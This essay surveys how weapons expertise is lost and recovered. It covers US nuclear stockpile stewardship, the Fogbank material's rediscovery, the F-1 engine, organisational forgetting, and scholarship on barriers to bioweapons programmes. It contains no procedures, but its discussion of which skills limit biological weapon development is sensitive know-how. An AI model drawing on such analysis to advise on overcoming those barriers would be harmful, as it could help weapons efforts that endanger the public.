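The government responded with a programme called Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship. During the Cold War, the laboratories had designed, tested and produced one weapon after another, usually replacing each before it grew old. Under stewardship, they keep the existing types indefinitely. They inspect the weapons for signs of ageing, work out what the changes mean and refurbish the weapons where necessary.

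The laboratories have replaced nuclear tests with faster computers, powerful lasers and experiments on plutonium that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They still rely on the results of old tests, because designers do not use a new simulation code until it can reproduce them. Stewardship is therefore a very large effort to codify weapons knowledge. The laboratories aim to predict a weapon's behaviour from basic physics, whereas Cold War designers relied on experience.

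Morale suffered in the first years after testing stopped. Los Alamos cut its workforce from about 15,600 to fewer than 12,500 between 1993 and 1995. Over the four years to 1996, it hired about 115 scientists and engineers and lost more than 400. Stewardship then brought the weapons laboratories several billion dollars a year, and recruitment improved.

These figures come from Laura McNamara, an anthropologist who spent six years observing weapons scientists and engineers at Los Alamos, starting in 1997. The title of her paper *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) is what a senior engineer used to tell his colleagues while pointing at a map of Nevada, where the tests took place.

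### Three generations of designers

Hugh Gusterson, the anthropologist who studied Livermore, places the end of testing in a longer history by dividing American weapons science into three periods, each with its own way of training newcomers (Gusterson 2005). He calls the first two "charismatic" and "routine", terms he takes from the sociologist Max Weber, who described how the authority of exceptional founders gives way to settled procedure. The founders invented the field as they went along, and their successors learned it through a regular cycle of designs and tests. Most of the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed belonged to this second generation.

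Gusterson calls the third period "virtual". Weapons designers in this period have to work out how laser experiments can help them understand ageing weapons. They apply modern physics to test data that had sat in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s, and they convert old two-dimensional codes into three-dimensional ones for new computers. Gusterson calls the decay of such a field "involution". He admits that his three periods are schematic, even contrived.

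On this account, the third generation depends on the second to explain the records it inherited, and fewer of the second generation remain available to help. A designer who was 30 at the time of the last test is 64 in 2026.

### Trying to save what the test generation knew

McNamara watched the laboratories try to preserve this knowledge while they still could. They scanned drawings and memos. Sandia, which was responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts, filmed veterans talking about past projects. Senior designers at Los Alamos set up a training programme called TITANS, in which new designers wrote a thesis and defended it before a panel of experienced ones.

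Older staff doubted that archives would be enough. A retired scientist who was annotating data from a 1980s test told McNamara that many things could affect the quality of the data, and that someone who had never worked on a test might not know to allow for them. "This is all in my head," he said. McNamara thought the problem was general, because people had written the documents for colleagues preparing the same test. Once that work ended, much of what the documents had meant to those colleagues was lost.

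None of the three laboratories fully committed to preserving what its staff knew. McNamara gives several reasons, which suggest that a government may let skills lapse even when it wants to keep its weapons. Some people doubted that stewardship required the full range of design and testing skills. Others saw practising these skills as a way around the test ban. In 1998 Sandia abruptly cancelled a flight test of a bomb guidance system after critics accused the laboratory of evading limits set by Congress. Sandia's managers had described the test as an exercise to keep engineers' skills sharp. Some also feared that a complete electronic record would be an irresistible target for spies. The most important reason was that the staff were busy with the weapons they already had.

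Stewardship needed designers and computer scientists, but it had much less use for the physicists who had measured the explosions in Nevada. By 2000 the average age in the physicists' division at Los Alamos was 49, and one of its groups had lost most of its members to retirement in four years. Few newcomers were learning their skills, which the United States would need if it wanted to test again.

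Even so, McNamara concluded that the weapons community was renewing itself. Gusterson had met people at Livermore who found stewardship boring, but McNamara found little such boredom among the designers she knew at Los Alamos. One young physicist worked closely with two of the laboratory's most respected designers, who told him stories about the days of testing and the importance of intuition. "I'm learning the lore," he told her. Apprenticeship had evidently survived in some form, though designers and their apprentices could no longer check their judgment against nuclear tests.

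From about 2000, the laboratories also developed formal methods to justify their confidence in the weapons. These methods estimate how much margin a weapon has before it would fail, and how uncertain that estimate is. Statisticians gained influence as a result. McNamara noted in 2006 that nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the American arsenal, although many of the most experienced people had gone.

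That shows the institution was healthy, but only a test could show that the experts' judgments were correct. A senior designer whom McNamara calls Robert said that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but weapons designers had only ever had nuclear tests. He wondered who would now certify the experts and their replacements.

### Sims and transactional knowledge

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, replied to MacKenzie and Spinardi in 2007. He thought they had paid too much attention to the few dozen designers and too little to everyone else. In his view, knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread across many specialities, which makes it more fragile than their thesis implies.

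McNamara's description of a nuclear test shows how widely the tacit knowledge was spread. After the designers had settled on an experiment, preparations could take several years and involve hundreds of people, including machinists, radiochemists, geologists, drillers, crane operators and security staff. She was confident that no single person had ever understood everything about it. If dozens of groups each hold a necessary part of the knowledge, the loss of any one can stop the work, and the remaining groups may not notice until they need it. A government could preserve the knowledge fairly cheaply if designers held all of it, by employing fifty of them and training their successors.

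Sims was especially interested in what he called transactional knowledge, the tacit knowledge that lets different specialist groups work together. The reports that factories sent to Livermore about scratched parts probably depended on it. Factory workers had to know which flaws a designer would care about, and designers had to know how to interpret the reports. People acquire this knowledge by working on the same job, and they can lose it when they stop working together, even if no one retires. An excellent designer and an excellent production engineer may no longer know what to expect from each other if their organisations have not built anything together for fifteen years.

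But Sims also replied that people keep changing weapons knowledge through new work after testing stops, so it is not a fixed body of knowledge that can only be lost. His main example was the surveillance of ageing weapons. Cold War designers had less reason to study how a warhead changes over several decades, since they expected to replace it. Their successors have had to specialise in this, and in doing so have formed new working relationships with the people who inspect and refurbish the weapons.

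These two claims are compatible because both follow from the idea that the knowledge exists in joint work. The knowledge can disappear quickly if the work stops, but if the work continues in a different form, some old skills disappear while new ones develop. MacKenzie and Spinardi could reply that skill in judging old warheads is a poor substitute for skill in designing new ones, and Sims's argument does not rule this out.

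Sims found some evidence on this point in the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a project to replace Cold War weapons with a new design. The new warhead would have margins against failure wide enough for the laboratories to certify it without a test. According to McNamara, Congress provided $25 million for further study in 2006. Designers, engineers and production plants had to plan a new warhead together for the first time since testing ended, and in Sims's view this partly restored the transactional knowledge they had lost.

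The recovery was only partial, and Congress stopped funding the project before anyone had built a warhead. The recovery also came less than fifteen years after the last test, when many people who had worked on tests were still at the laboratories or could come back to advise. It is good evidence that an organisation can regain lost working relationships while its veterans are available, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after they had died.

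Despite his criticisms of the thesis, Sims concluded that nuclear weapons would be uninvented within a generation or two if the United States closed its laboratories and plants completely, which is close to MacKenzie and Spinardi's figure of two generations. Neither estimate rests on observation, because no complex of this size has stayed closed for that long. Sims disagreed with them mainly about what would happen if the institutions stayed open and only testing and new design stopped, and the American record so far supports him on that.

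McNamara reached a similar view through different reasoning. She regarded the laboratories' commitment to nuclear deterrence as the most important protection against the loss of knowledge, because it gave new people a reason to join and to learn from experienced staff. Ritchie likewise thinks lasting disarmament would require a change in what nuclear weapons mean to people. If this is right, the loss of skill would follow a political decision to give up the weapons and could make that decision harder to undo, but would be unlikely to cause it.

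### The return of warhead development

Weapons work has since grown again. The Government Accountability Office's audit for Congress, *National Nuclear Security Administration* (July 2026), found that the agency that runs the weapons laboratories and plants had five weapon modernisation programmes under way, with estimated costs ranging from about $100 million to $28 billion each. The agency is also rebuilding its capacity to make plutonium and uranium components. Officials called this its busiest period in three decades. About 59,000 contractor employees work at its eight sites.

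This activity makes the United States much less likely to lose its design and production skills by accident. Engineers and factory staff are working together on real weapons again, which Sims says they need to do. But the designers of one new weapon, the W93 warhead for submarine-launched missiles, will have to certify it without a nuclear test, which their predecessors regarded as the final check.

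GAO was less satisfied with the agency's planning for people. In 2024 the agency drew up a 20-year plan for its science and engineering base that ranked 46 investments in facilities by priority. It also collected estimates of the staff and equipment its sites would need, but it did not fully assess them and had no plans to do so. GAO recommended that it complete the analysis, and the agency outlined steps it would take. This suggests that buildings are easier to plan for than skills, but GAO did not try to judge whether the laboratories' experts are as good as they used to be.

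The moratorium on testing was still in place at the time of the audit. According to GAO, the government holds that it does not need nuclear explosions to ensure that its weapons are safe and effective. Some people outside government want it to be ready to test anyway. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2025), a defence think tank, called for "immediate corrective action" so that the United States could carry out a fully instrumented test within two years. It proposed setting money aside in advance for the preparations.

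The wording implies that the institute thinks the country could not currently meet that deadline. Even if the institute is right, this is weak evidence of lost skill, because preparing a single test could take several years during the Cold War, when the crews were experienced and the equipment was in regular use. A crew assembled today would have the old records and perhaps a few elderly advisers, but most members would never have taken part in a test.

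## Can a lost manufacturing process be recovered?

The best-documented lost process in the American weapons complex is the one for making Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The United States stopped producing Fogbank around 1990, decided in 2000 that it needed more, and was making usable material again by the spring of 2008. Its engineers recovered the process with help that a country would lack if it had stopped making nuclear weapons long ago.

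### How the United States lost Fogbank

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, began making Fogbank in the mid-1970s. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, Y-12 closed the production building after finishing the last W76 in 1989. But the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons plants, dates the decision to end production to the early 1990s. Nobody was planning to refurbish the W76 then, so the agency had no obvious reason to preserve the skill.

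In 2000 NNSA began a programme to refurbish the W76, which required new Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, NNSA had kept few records of how the material was made in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. The production facilities were gone too, apart from a pilot plant that had made small quantities for testing.

The agency knew from the start that this was one of the programme's biggest risks, and it planned three precautions. It would open a new plant early enough to allow two years of trial production, practise at the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute that was easier to make. GAO found that the agency failed to carry out any of them effectively.

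NNSA meant to open the new plant in March 2005. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and the site had little recent experience managing such a project. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. It also disagreed with NNSA about the safety rules, and NNSA told it late in the project to apply stricter ones. The manager of the warhead programme, who had no authority over the construction, could not settle the dispute. The plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning the process.

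In 2000, NNSA dropped the idea of a substitute for Fogbank because it was confident that it could make the material again, having done so before. Los Alamos could not yet show by computer simulation that a substitute would behave in exactly the same way, and the Navy preferred a material that had been proven in nuclear tests. Staff at the pilot plant worked on Fogbank from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. They resumed in 2004 and found that certain techniques had a large effect on quality, but they did less work than the agency had planned.

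In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for the laboratories and plants, and began work on a substitute after all. Despite this effort, NNSA missed the September 2007 deadline and completed the first refurbished warhead a year late.

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on fixing the production problems and $23 million on the substitute. The other $24 million went to keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby for a year, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills. (A total of $92 million also circulates, but it seems to count the substitute twice.) So less than a third of the overrun was spent on getting the process to work, though the breakdown excludes the cost of building the new plant.

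### The impurity

Los Alamos published its own account in a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". According to TWZ's summary, staff reconstructed the process from historical records and ran it in the new plant, which met modern health and safety requirements. The Fogbank they produced was purer than the original and lacked an impurity that turned out to be essential.

The investigators found that the impurity subtly changed the material's structure, and that a later manufacturing step depended on this change. The original makers had never documented, tested or controlled the impurity. Modern purification removed more of it, so the final product was worse. The team then worked out how much of the impurity the material needed, added that amount in a separate step and monitored it.

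The original makers presumably never needed to know what the impurity did. The material usually worked as long as their purification left roughly the same amount of impurity behind, so they had no reason to suspect that it depended on the impurity. They had production failures similar to those of the 2000s, but evidently got past them without finding the cause. Someone had to change the amount of impurity to discover what it did, and their successors did so by accident.

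The laser builders Harry Collins studied also did not know which features of their equipment mattered, but a visitor to one of their laboratories could still learn by copying a laser that worked. By 2000 there was no working Fogbank plant to visit, and even if NNSA had interviewed every retired worker, none could have explained the impurity. A veteran might have noticed sooner that something was wrong with the new batches, but finding out why would still have taken an investigation.

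Even careful records can miss something essential to a manufacturing process, which is encouraging for uninvention in one way. But the team that reinvented the process ended up understanding the material better than the original team did. It could write down the right amount of an impurity that the original team had included by accident, and a third team could follow that instruction without repeating the investigation. Now that this knowledge is explicit, it will be harder to lose.

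### Lost expertise or poor management?

The delay became public during a debate over the future of the American arsenal. *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, a May 2009 Los Angeles Times article, described it as apparent confirmation that expertise was eroding as Cold War scientists and engineers retired. Philip Coyle, a former deputy director of Livermore, told the newspaper he did not know how it happened "that we forgot how to make fogbank".

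NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank in answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said it had met the difficulties to be expected with any new production line for a complex material, but accepted that the departure of experienced staff had made the job harder. It also said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

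This denial is hard to reconcile with the record. NNSA may well have had a recipe, since its staff rebuilt the process from documents. But the recipe did not produce usable material, and nobody at the agency knew why. If knowing how to make something means being able to make it, NNSA had lost that knowledge, even if it still had the recipe.

In *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009), the Center, an arms control group in Washington, argued that GAO had found terrible management and that the newspaper had mistaken this for a lack of technical expertise. GAO concluded that NNSA might have avoided the delay and the extra cost by following its own plan. It noted that the plant opened about a year late, which almost exactly matched the delay in the warhead programme.

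NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* went further and made recovery sound too easy, saying that the agency had only needed to give Fogbank some emphasis. Under Code Blue, the agency gave Fogbank a great deal of emphasis and still missed the deadline, and production did not succeed until about a year after the agency found the bad batches.

All of these parties had something at stake. According to NukeWatch, supporters of the Reliable Replacement Warhead had used the Fogbank trouble to argue that the country could not keep refurbishing old designs forever. In July 2009 six senators asked for a ten-year funding plan for the arsenal to accompany a new arms treaty with Russia. The journalist Walter Pincus linked their request to Fogbank, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported. Arms control advocates feared that talk of lost expertise would become a reason to resume nuclear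 testing, and NNSA had its own reputation to protect.

The two explanations are compatible, and NNSA's original plan helps to separate their effects. The agency expected that, if everything went well, relearning the process would take a new plant and two years of trial production. Poor management then added about another year and most of the $69 million.

The loss of expertise may also have contributed to the bad management, because an organisation that has lost a skill may be unable to judge how much it has lost. According to GAO, NNSA's own review of an earlier refurbishment, of the W87 warhead, had warned against assuming that past success could be repeated. NNSA then made that assumption about Fogbank when it dropped the substitute. People who had made the material might have warned that it was hard to make reliably, but almost all of them had left.

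### Why recovery was possible

Fogbank is mainly an example of losing know-how that could have been written down but had not been. Once somebody discovered the decisive fact, it could be written into a specification. The country had also lost equipment, and the quarrels over construction and safety suggest that the people involved were out of practice at working together. There is much less evidence that the country lost skills nobody could put into words. The techniques that mattered at the pilot plant may have involved such skills, but the public accounts are too vague to tell.

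MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined a gap of two generations, but only about ten years after production ended, NNSA had hardly anyone left who knew the process. Many of the former workers were probably still alive, but they had retired or moved on, and the agency had trained no successors. A small, specialised group can disappear from an organisation much sooner than a whole profession dies out.

NNSA was nevertheless in a very good position to recover. It had historical records, a pilot plant, and warheads in its stockpile that still contained the original material. It could call on commercial firms and three fully staffed national laboratories, and it had enough money to work on a substitute at the same time. A country that had closed its whole weapons complex would have few of these advantages, so eight years is better read as how long recovery can take under good conditions than as an estimate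 for a disarmed state.

In one respect, though, NNSA had set itself an unusually hard task. The new material had to match the old one very closely, because the warhead had passed its nuclear tests with the old one and the United States was no longer testing. A country designing a new weapon would not have to reproduce Fogbank. It could choose a material that was easier to make and design the weapon around it, as NNSA itself considered doing. Better computer models also made the lost process less necessary. By 2007, when NNSA had almost recovered it, Los Alamos expected to be able to certify a substitute within about two years.

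The new plant later closed for a more ordinary reason, a chemical spill in December 2014. More than three weeks after the spill, NNSA still would not say when production would resume, as Jacobson (2015) reported in *Purification Facility Remains Shutdown After Chemical Spill*. The closure lasted months, but the staff and the documents were still there, and there is no sign that anyone had to work out the process again.

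### Other materials

Besides Fogbank, GAO examined the refurbishment of the B61 bomb, for which NNSA had planned to reuse an old plastic that it no longer made. When tests suggested that the plastic was unsuitable, NNSA spent an extra $11 million trying to develop a better one and failed. It could use the old plastic after all because the military dropped the requirement that the plastic could not meet, and because the agency could take the plastic from other B61s that were being dismantled. A large stockpile of old weapons lets a country work around a lost process in this way, which would be impossible for a country that had destroyed its weapons.

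The same difficulties may now affect explosives. In 2020 a GAO director told Congress that future warheads would need explosives that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993, and she cited Fogbank as a warning. In March 2025 GAO counted 66 risks that NNSA had identified in the supply of its 11 key explosive products. Some material from NNSA's main supplier, an Army ammunition plant, had failed to meet specifications. According to NNSA documents, several properties important to an explosive's performance were difficult to specify.

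This last point is the closest parallel to Fogbank, where the specification omitted the property that mattered. But most of the 2025 findings concern old buildings, a supplier whose main customer is the Department of Defense, and increased demand from the war in Ukraine and the warhead programmes. GAO had reported in 2019 that NNSA was struggling to recruit and train qualified staff, which could lead to a loss of skill, but a shortage of explosives is not in itself evidence that people have forgotten how to make them.

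Recovery depends heavily on how well each factory kept its records. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores in the American arsenal between 1952 and 1989. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of the plant's papers in a Denver vault, including laboratory notebooks and welding procedures. In the 1990s the weapons laboratories set up a Knowledge Preservation Project because, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995), scientists feared that without it the country could not restart production in 10 or 20 years. The Fogbank case suggests that such archives will help a great deal but will still have gaps, some because the original workers did not know there was anything to record.

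### The F-1 rocket engine

A similar gap appeared in a civil programme that kept far more of its paperwork. Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon and last flew in 1973. Lee Hutchinson's article for Ars Technica, *How NASA brought the monstrous F-1 "moon rocket" engine back to life* (2013), explains that the documents had survived, despite a popular story that NASA lost the plans, but that they did not fully describe the engines the factory had built.

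Skilled welders and machinists had made much of each engine by hand. They adjusted parts to make them fit and work, and often kept the details in their heads or their own notes. The finished engines therefore differed from the drawings and from one another. Someone who followed the drawings exactly would have missed many of the small corrections that made the engine work.

A team of young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center filled in some of these gaps by taking apart stored engines. They scanned the parts to make accurate computer models, and in January 2013 they test-fired a gas generator, the component that drives the engine's pumps. They did not need to recover every welder's technique, because modern manufacturing methods would let a new version use fewer parts and much less hand welding.

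The recovery was partial, since NASA never built a new F-1. The team showed that it understood the old hardware, which is easier than manufacturing it. It also had complete engines to examine, just as NNSA had old warheads. Both cases suggest that surviving artefacts can make up for some of what the documents leave out, so a government that wanted a technology to stay lost would have to consider artefacts in museums and storerooms as well as archives.

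### How quickly manufacturers forget

Economists have tried to measure this kind of loss in ordinary industry. Manufacturers usually need less labour per unit as they gain experience. The simplest way to measure experience is to count everything a firm has ever made, but this assumes that it forgets nothing. Studies of organisational forgetting let the stock of experience shrink over time:

*K*ₜ = *λK*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ

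Here *K* is the stock of experience, *q* is recent output, and *λ* is the share of the old stock that survives from one period to the next. Researchers estimate *λ* by finding the value that best fits the firm's production record. If *λ* is 1, the firm loses no experience.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, applied this method to monthly output and labour figures from the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They found that only about 75 per cent of the stock of experience survived from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have about 3 per cent of its experience left after a year.

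Later work suggests that this remarkably fast rate of loss is an overestimate. Peter Thompson used new data in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) and estimated a loss of about 5 per cent a month, which would leave a little over half after a year. Estimates for the same ships evidently vary widely, depending on the data and on what else the researcher allows for.

Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) used Lockheed's records of the labour used to build its L-1011 airliner. When the company cut production sharply in the mid-1970s, each aircraft began to take more labour, although the total number built was still rising. A model without forgetting could not explain this. Benkard estimated that about 61 per cent of Lockheed's experience survived from one year to the next. At that rate, if production had stopped completely, about 8 per cent (0.61⁵) would have been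 left after five years.

Losing 92 per cent of its stock of experience would make Lockheed less efficient at building airliners, but it could still build them. Suppose that labour per aircraft falls by 20 per cent each time experience doubles, a common rule of thumb in the industry. Falling to 8 per cent of the old stock means halving it about three and a half times, and each halving raises the labour needed by a quarter. The first new aircraft would take a little over twice as much labour as before, which might ruin the company.

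The studies measured factories that stayed in production, so they could hardly have found that losing experience does more than slow the work. The shipyards and Lockheed still had their plans, tools and suppliers, and enough experienced people to keep production going. In this model, a manufacturer that has lost most of its experience takes longer to do the job. The model doesn't include the possibility that the product stops working because nobody remembers an essential step.

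For a time, NNSA could not produce usable Fogbank even with extra labour and money. Then a discovery about an impurity made production possible again. A yearly rate of forgetting can't predict this kind of failure, which depends on whether a particular piece of knowledge has survived. The rates do suggest that efficiency fades within a few years of a halt in production, but they give no reason to think that the technology itself disappears as quickly.

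## Does the argument hold for biological weapons?

Biological weapons are a clearer test of whether tacit knowledge matters than nuclear weapons, because in a nuclear programme it is hard to separate the delay caused by missing skill from the delay in producing uranium or plutonium. The raw material for a biological weapon is a microbe or a toxin, and most of the equipment has ordinary uses in medicine and industry, so a government can buy it without first building a special industry. If tacit knowledge mattered little, biological weapons should have been quick and cheap to develop.

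Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that they were neither. She teaches biodefence at George Mason University, and between 2008 and 2012 she interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. Her first reason is that living organisms change and react to their surroundings and handling, so staff have to learn by long trial and error. Experience with one microbe is of limited help with another. Developing a weapon also takes several stages, each with different specialists, and problems at a late stage often send the work back to an earlier one.

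No member of such a team knows how to do the whole job. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls the members' combined knowledge "communal knowledge", an idea close to Sims's transactional knowledge. She concludes that a programme's success depends mainly on how it is run: whether specialists work side by side, stay long enough to learn, and can admit failures to their managers.

### Five programmes compared

Her evidence comes from two very large state programmes, two small ones, and Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's collection of long extracts from the book, includes these figures:

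| Programme | Length | Cost | Staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 60 years | about $35 billion | Included experienced weapons specialists | Bombs filled with several traditional agents; work on engineered ones stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | about $700 million | Included experienced weapons specialists | A small arsenal of bombs with half a dozen agents |
| Iraq | 20 years | over $80 million in the last five years | Mostly scientists new to weapons work | Ineffective bombs |
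| South Africa | 12 years | over $30 million | Mostly scientists new to weapons work | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | about $10 million | Novices | Failure at every stage |

The Soviet Union spent about fifty times as much as the United States on biological weapons but still did not produce the new generation of weapons it set out to develop in the 1970s. In *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, a review of the book, Nolan (2016) blames secrecy. Soviet scientists had little contact with colleagues, even in their own laboratories, and KGB officers reported on their progress. Some scientists falsified results, and others followed orders they knew would lead nowhere. The work went better on the few occasions when the government let scientists talk more freely.

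American scientists could consult one another and outside academics much more easily, at least after the first few years. Their difficulties came from how the programme was managed. About a dozen agencies had a say in it, and it had a low priority and was repeatedly reorganised. It could research, produce and test biological weapons but never made one that suited the armed forces.

The smaller programmes started with less expertise and managed it worse. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said in a Hear This Idea interview, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, that Iraq replaced competent scientists with people loyal to the government, and that a dentist ran one of the South African facilities because the head of the programme trusted him. Aum Shinrikyo moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid detection and lost some of what its members had learned. She thinks the measures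 that hide any covert programme also keep its staff from learning from one another.

The interviews also suggest how long it takes to learn weapons work under good conditions. When the Soviet government founded Vector, a virus research centre in Siberia, in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists from a nearby university. Weapons specialists from another site trained the recruits, who still needed about five years to become competent. American veterans, who had nobody to teach them, said it had taken them about two decades. Vector's five years is similar to the five to ten years that American laboratories needed to train a nuclear weapons designer.

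In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discuss the book, mostly with approval. The most searching criticism comes from one contributor, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who objects that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never defines success. South Africa's programme counts as a failure in her comparison, yet its main task was to supply poisons for assassinations, and death squads used them extensively. Hymans also thinks the anthrax that leaked from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. A weapon for killing civilians indiscriminately may take less skill than her cases suggest, because it doesn't have to be predictable or spare friendly troops, as a battlefield weapon does.

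Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was so badly organised. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have protected scientists from political interference, whereas the Iraqi programme, with about a hundred people, was too small to protect them. If he is right, size and fragmentation can help a programme as well as hinder it, and five cases are too few to show which effect is stronger.

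The rarity of biological weapons is also weak evidence that they are hard to make. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, describes in its introduction a study which found that 23 countries have had or probably had a programme since 1915, and that most gave it up by the time they joined the treaty banning such weapons. Many of those governments may have decided that they had no use for the weapons. Better evidence for the importance of skill comes from what happened inside programmes that had money, material and strong motivation to succeed.

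### From Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk

After the accident at Sverdlovsk, the Soviet government moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The transfer should have been easy, since the government already had people who had made anthrax and would pay for whatever the new plant needed.

The move did cross an organisational boundary. CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, lists Sverdlovsk as a Ministry of Defence site and Stepnogorsk as a Biopreparat site. Biopreparat was nominally civilian, but the ministry funded it and a lieutenant general ran it, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

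Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that both superpowers suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved weapons work from one site or team to another. She writes that large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon began in the late 1980s, most of a decade after the accident. Construction presumably took some of that time, so the dates do not show how long it took to transfer the skill.

In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, the political scientist Kathleen Vogel studied a former Soviet bioweapons plant in Kazakhstan. She concluded that money, recipes and equipment were not enough to develop a militarily useful weapon, because some of the necessary skill came from the staff's years of experience.

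But the transfer eventually worked. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, by the time the Soviet Union collapsed, the Stepnogorsk plant was ready to produce several hundred metric tons of anthrax and other agents if war broke out.

### Can outsiders repeat a published experiment?

Much of the public worry about biological weapons concerns published research. In 2011 and 2012, American advisers debated whether terrorists could reproduce a modified influenza virus from two articles in *Nature* and *Science*. The eight-page article in *Science* drew on ten years of preparation and four years of research by a large team, and most of the team's practical experience could not have fitted into any article.

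Vogel examined an earlier case, a New York laboratory's synthesis of poliovirus, announced in 2002. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley retold her findings in the interview. Much of the experiment depended on one preparatory task that students learn in ordinary courses, but some members of the laboratory were noticeably better at it than others. A young researcher came from Belgium to learn it and could do it after about a year, but he could not repeat it when he went home. The people involved suspected some difference in local conditions that nobody had measured. Even the New York laboratory sometimes failed.

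This case goes further than Collins's study of the laser, because the visitor had learned in person from people who could do the work and still could not do it elsewhere. It involves only one researcher and one task, though, and the Glasgow physicist who repeated the sapphire measurement in California had no such trouble. It also does not show that a well-funded team would have kept failing.

Vogel herself was cautious about basing policy on such findings. In her 2006 paper *Bioweapons proliferation*, she argued that existing ideas about tacit knowledge were not enough to assess the threat or design specific measures against it. She noted that some people would think this especially true of biology, where techniques keep advancing and spreading.

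### Does new technology replace skill?

There is a strong case against applying the argument to biological weapons, because biologists have repeatedly turned difficult procedures into routine ones. They do this partly through black-boxing, which means building a skill into a machine or kit that people without the skill can buy and use. A laboratory can also pay a contractor to do a step it cannot do itself, and students now learn techniques that their teachers had to work out. If this continues, a programme that starts after a long break may never need the skills its predecessors lost.

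Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, described three advances of this kind. In the 1980s scientists developed PCR, a way of copying genetic material in large quantities. Synthetic biologists then automated the construction of DNA and began to standardise biological parts. In 2012 researchers published CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool far easier to use than earlier ones. By 2015 other laboratories were adopting it quickly, and one group had tried it on human embryos. The spread of CRISPR is probably the best evidence for the de-skilling argument, because it took only three years, much less than a chain of apprenticeships would suggest, although the people who adopted it were already trained biologists.

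One essay in the collection by Bertherat and colleagues says that such advances allow a wider range of actors to cause catastrophic harm. CTC Sentinel (2022), a terrorism journal published at West Point, described a capability that was still beyond amateurs but within the skills of a trained individual, though that person might lack the material and infrastructure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds nearly the opposite view, that materials are easy to get and skill is scarce.

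She replies that black-boxing shifts the need for skill but does not remove it. A former student of hers studied PCR machines, which laboratories everywhere use, and found that they automate only one step. Scientists who buy kits often run into new problems and ask colleagues online for help, then find that someone else's solution does not work in their own laboratory. George Mason University (2024), summarising the interview, extends the point to AI, saying that new tools require new expertise to solve the problems they create.

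This reply convincingly rebuts the claim that a machine can make anyone an expert, but it does not show that the work still requires as much skill. A biologist who needs help with a kit may still need far less training than one doing the same work without it. Routine tools can therefore let more people carry out each task, although a team still needs experience to find out why the tasks fail when combined. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is strongest for the later stages of weapons work, which have the least in common with ordinary research. It is weaker for laboratory tasks that thousands of civilian scientists perform and that companies have commercial reasons to simplify.

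She says she would change her mind if technology made microbes behave predictably and let scientists switch easily from one to another, because that would remove much of the difficulty peculiar to biological weapons. She also doubts that a machine could capture a practitioner's judgment. Researchers have begun to test this in trials of AI help for laboratory novices. The reader who compiled the extracts from her book recommends it warmly but thinks she is too optimistic that these barriers will survive future progress.

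### The American programme after 1969

President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. A scientist who was 30 then would be 87 in 2026, so the hiatus has lasted about as long as the two generations MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the United States has lost the specialists who could say with authority whether a feared development in biological weapons is realistic, as working specialists still can in the nuclear field. She believes this has helped sustain an exaggerated idea of how easy biological weapons are to make. That idea may itself do harm. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then deputy head of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had considered biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how simply they could be produced.

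Even former weapons scientists at first underestimated how much knowledge a biological weapon requires. When an interviewer asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, he said that of course they could. She then asked him to go through the stages one at a time. At each stage he thought of something else they would have to know, and by the end he had decided that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way. A government that wanted to record such knowledge would have to question its experts just as closely.

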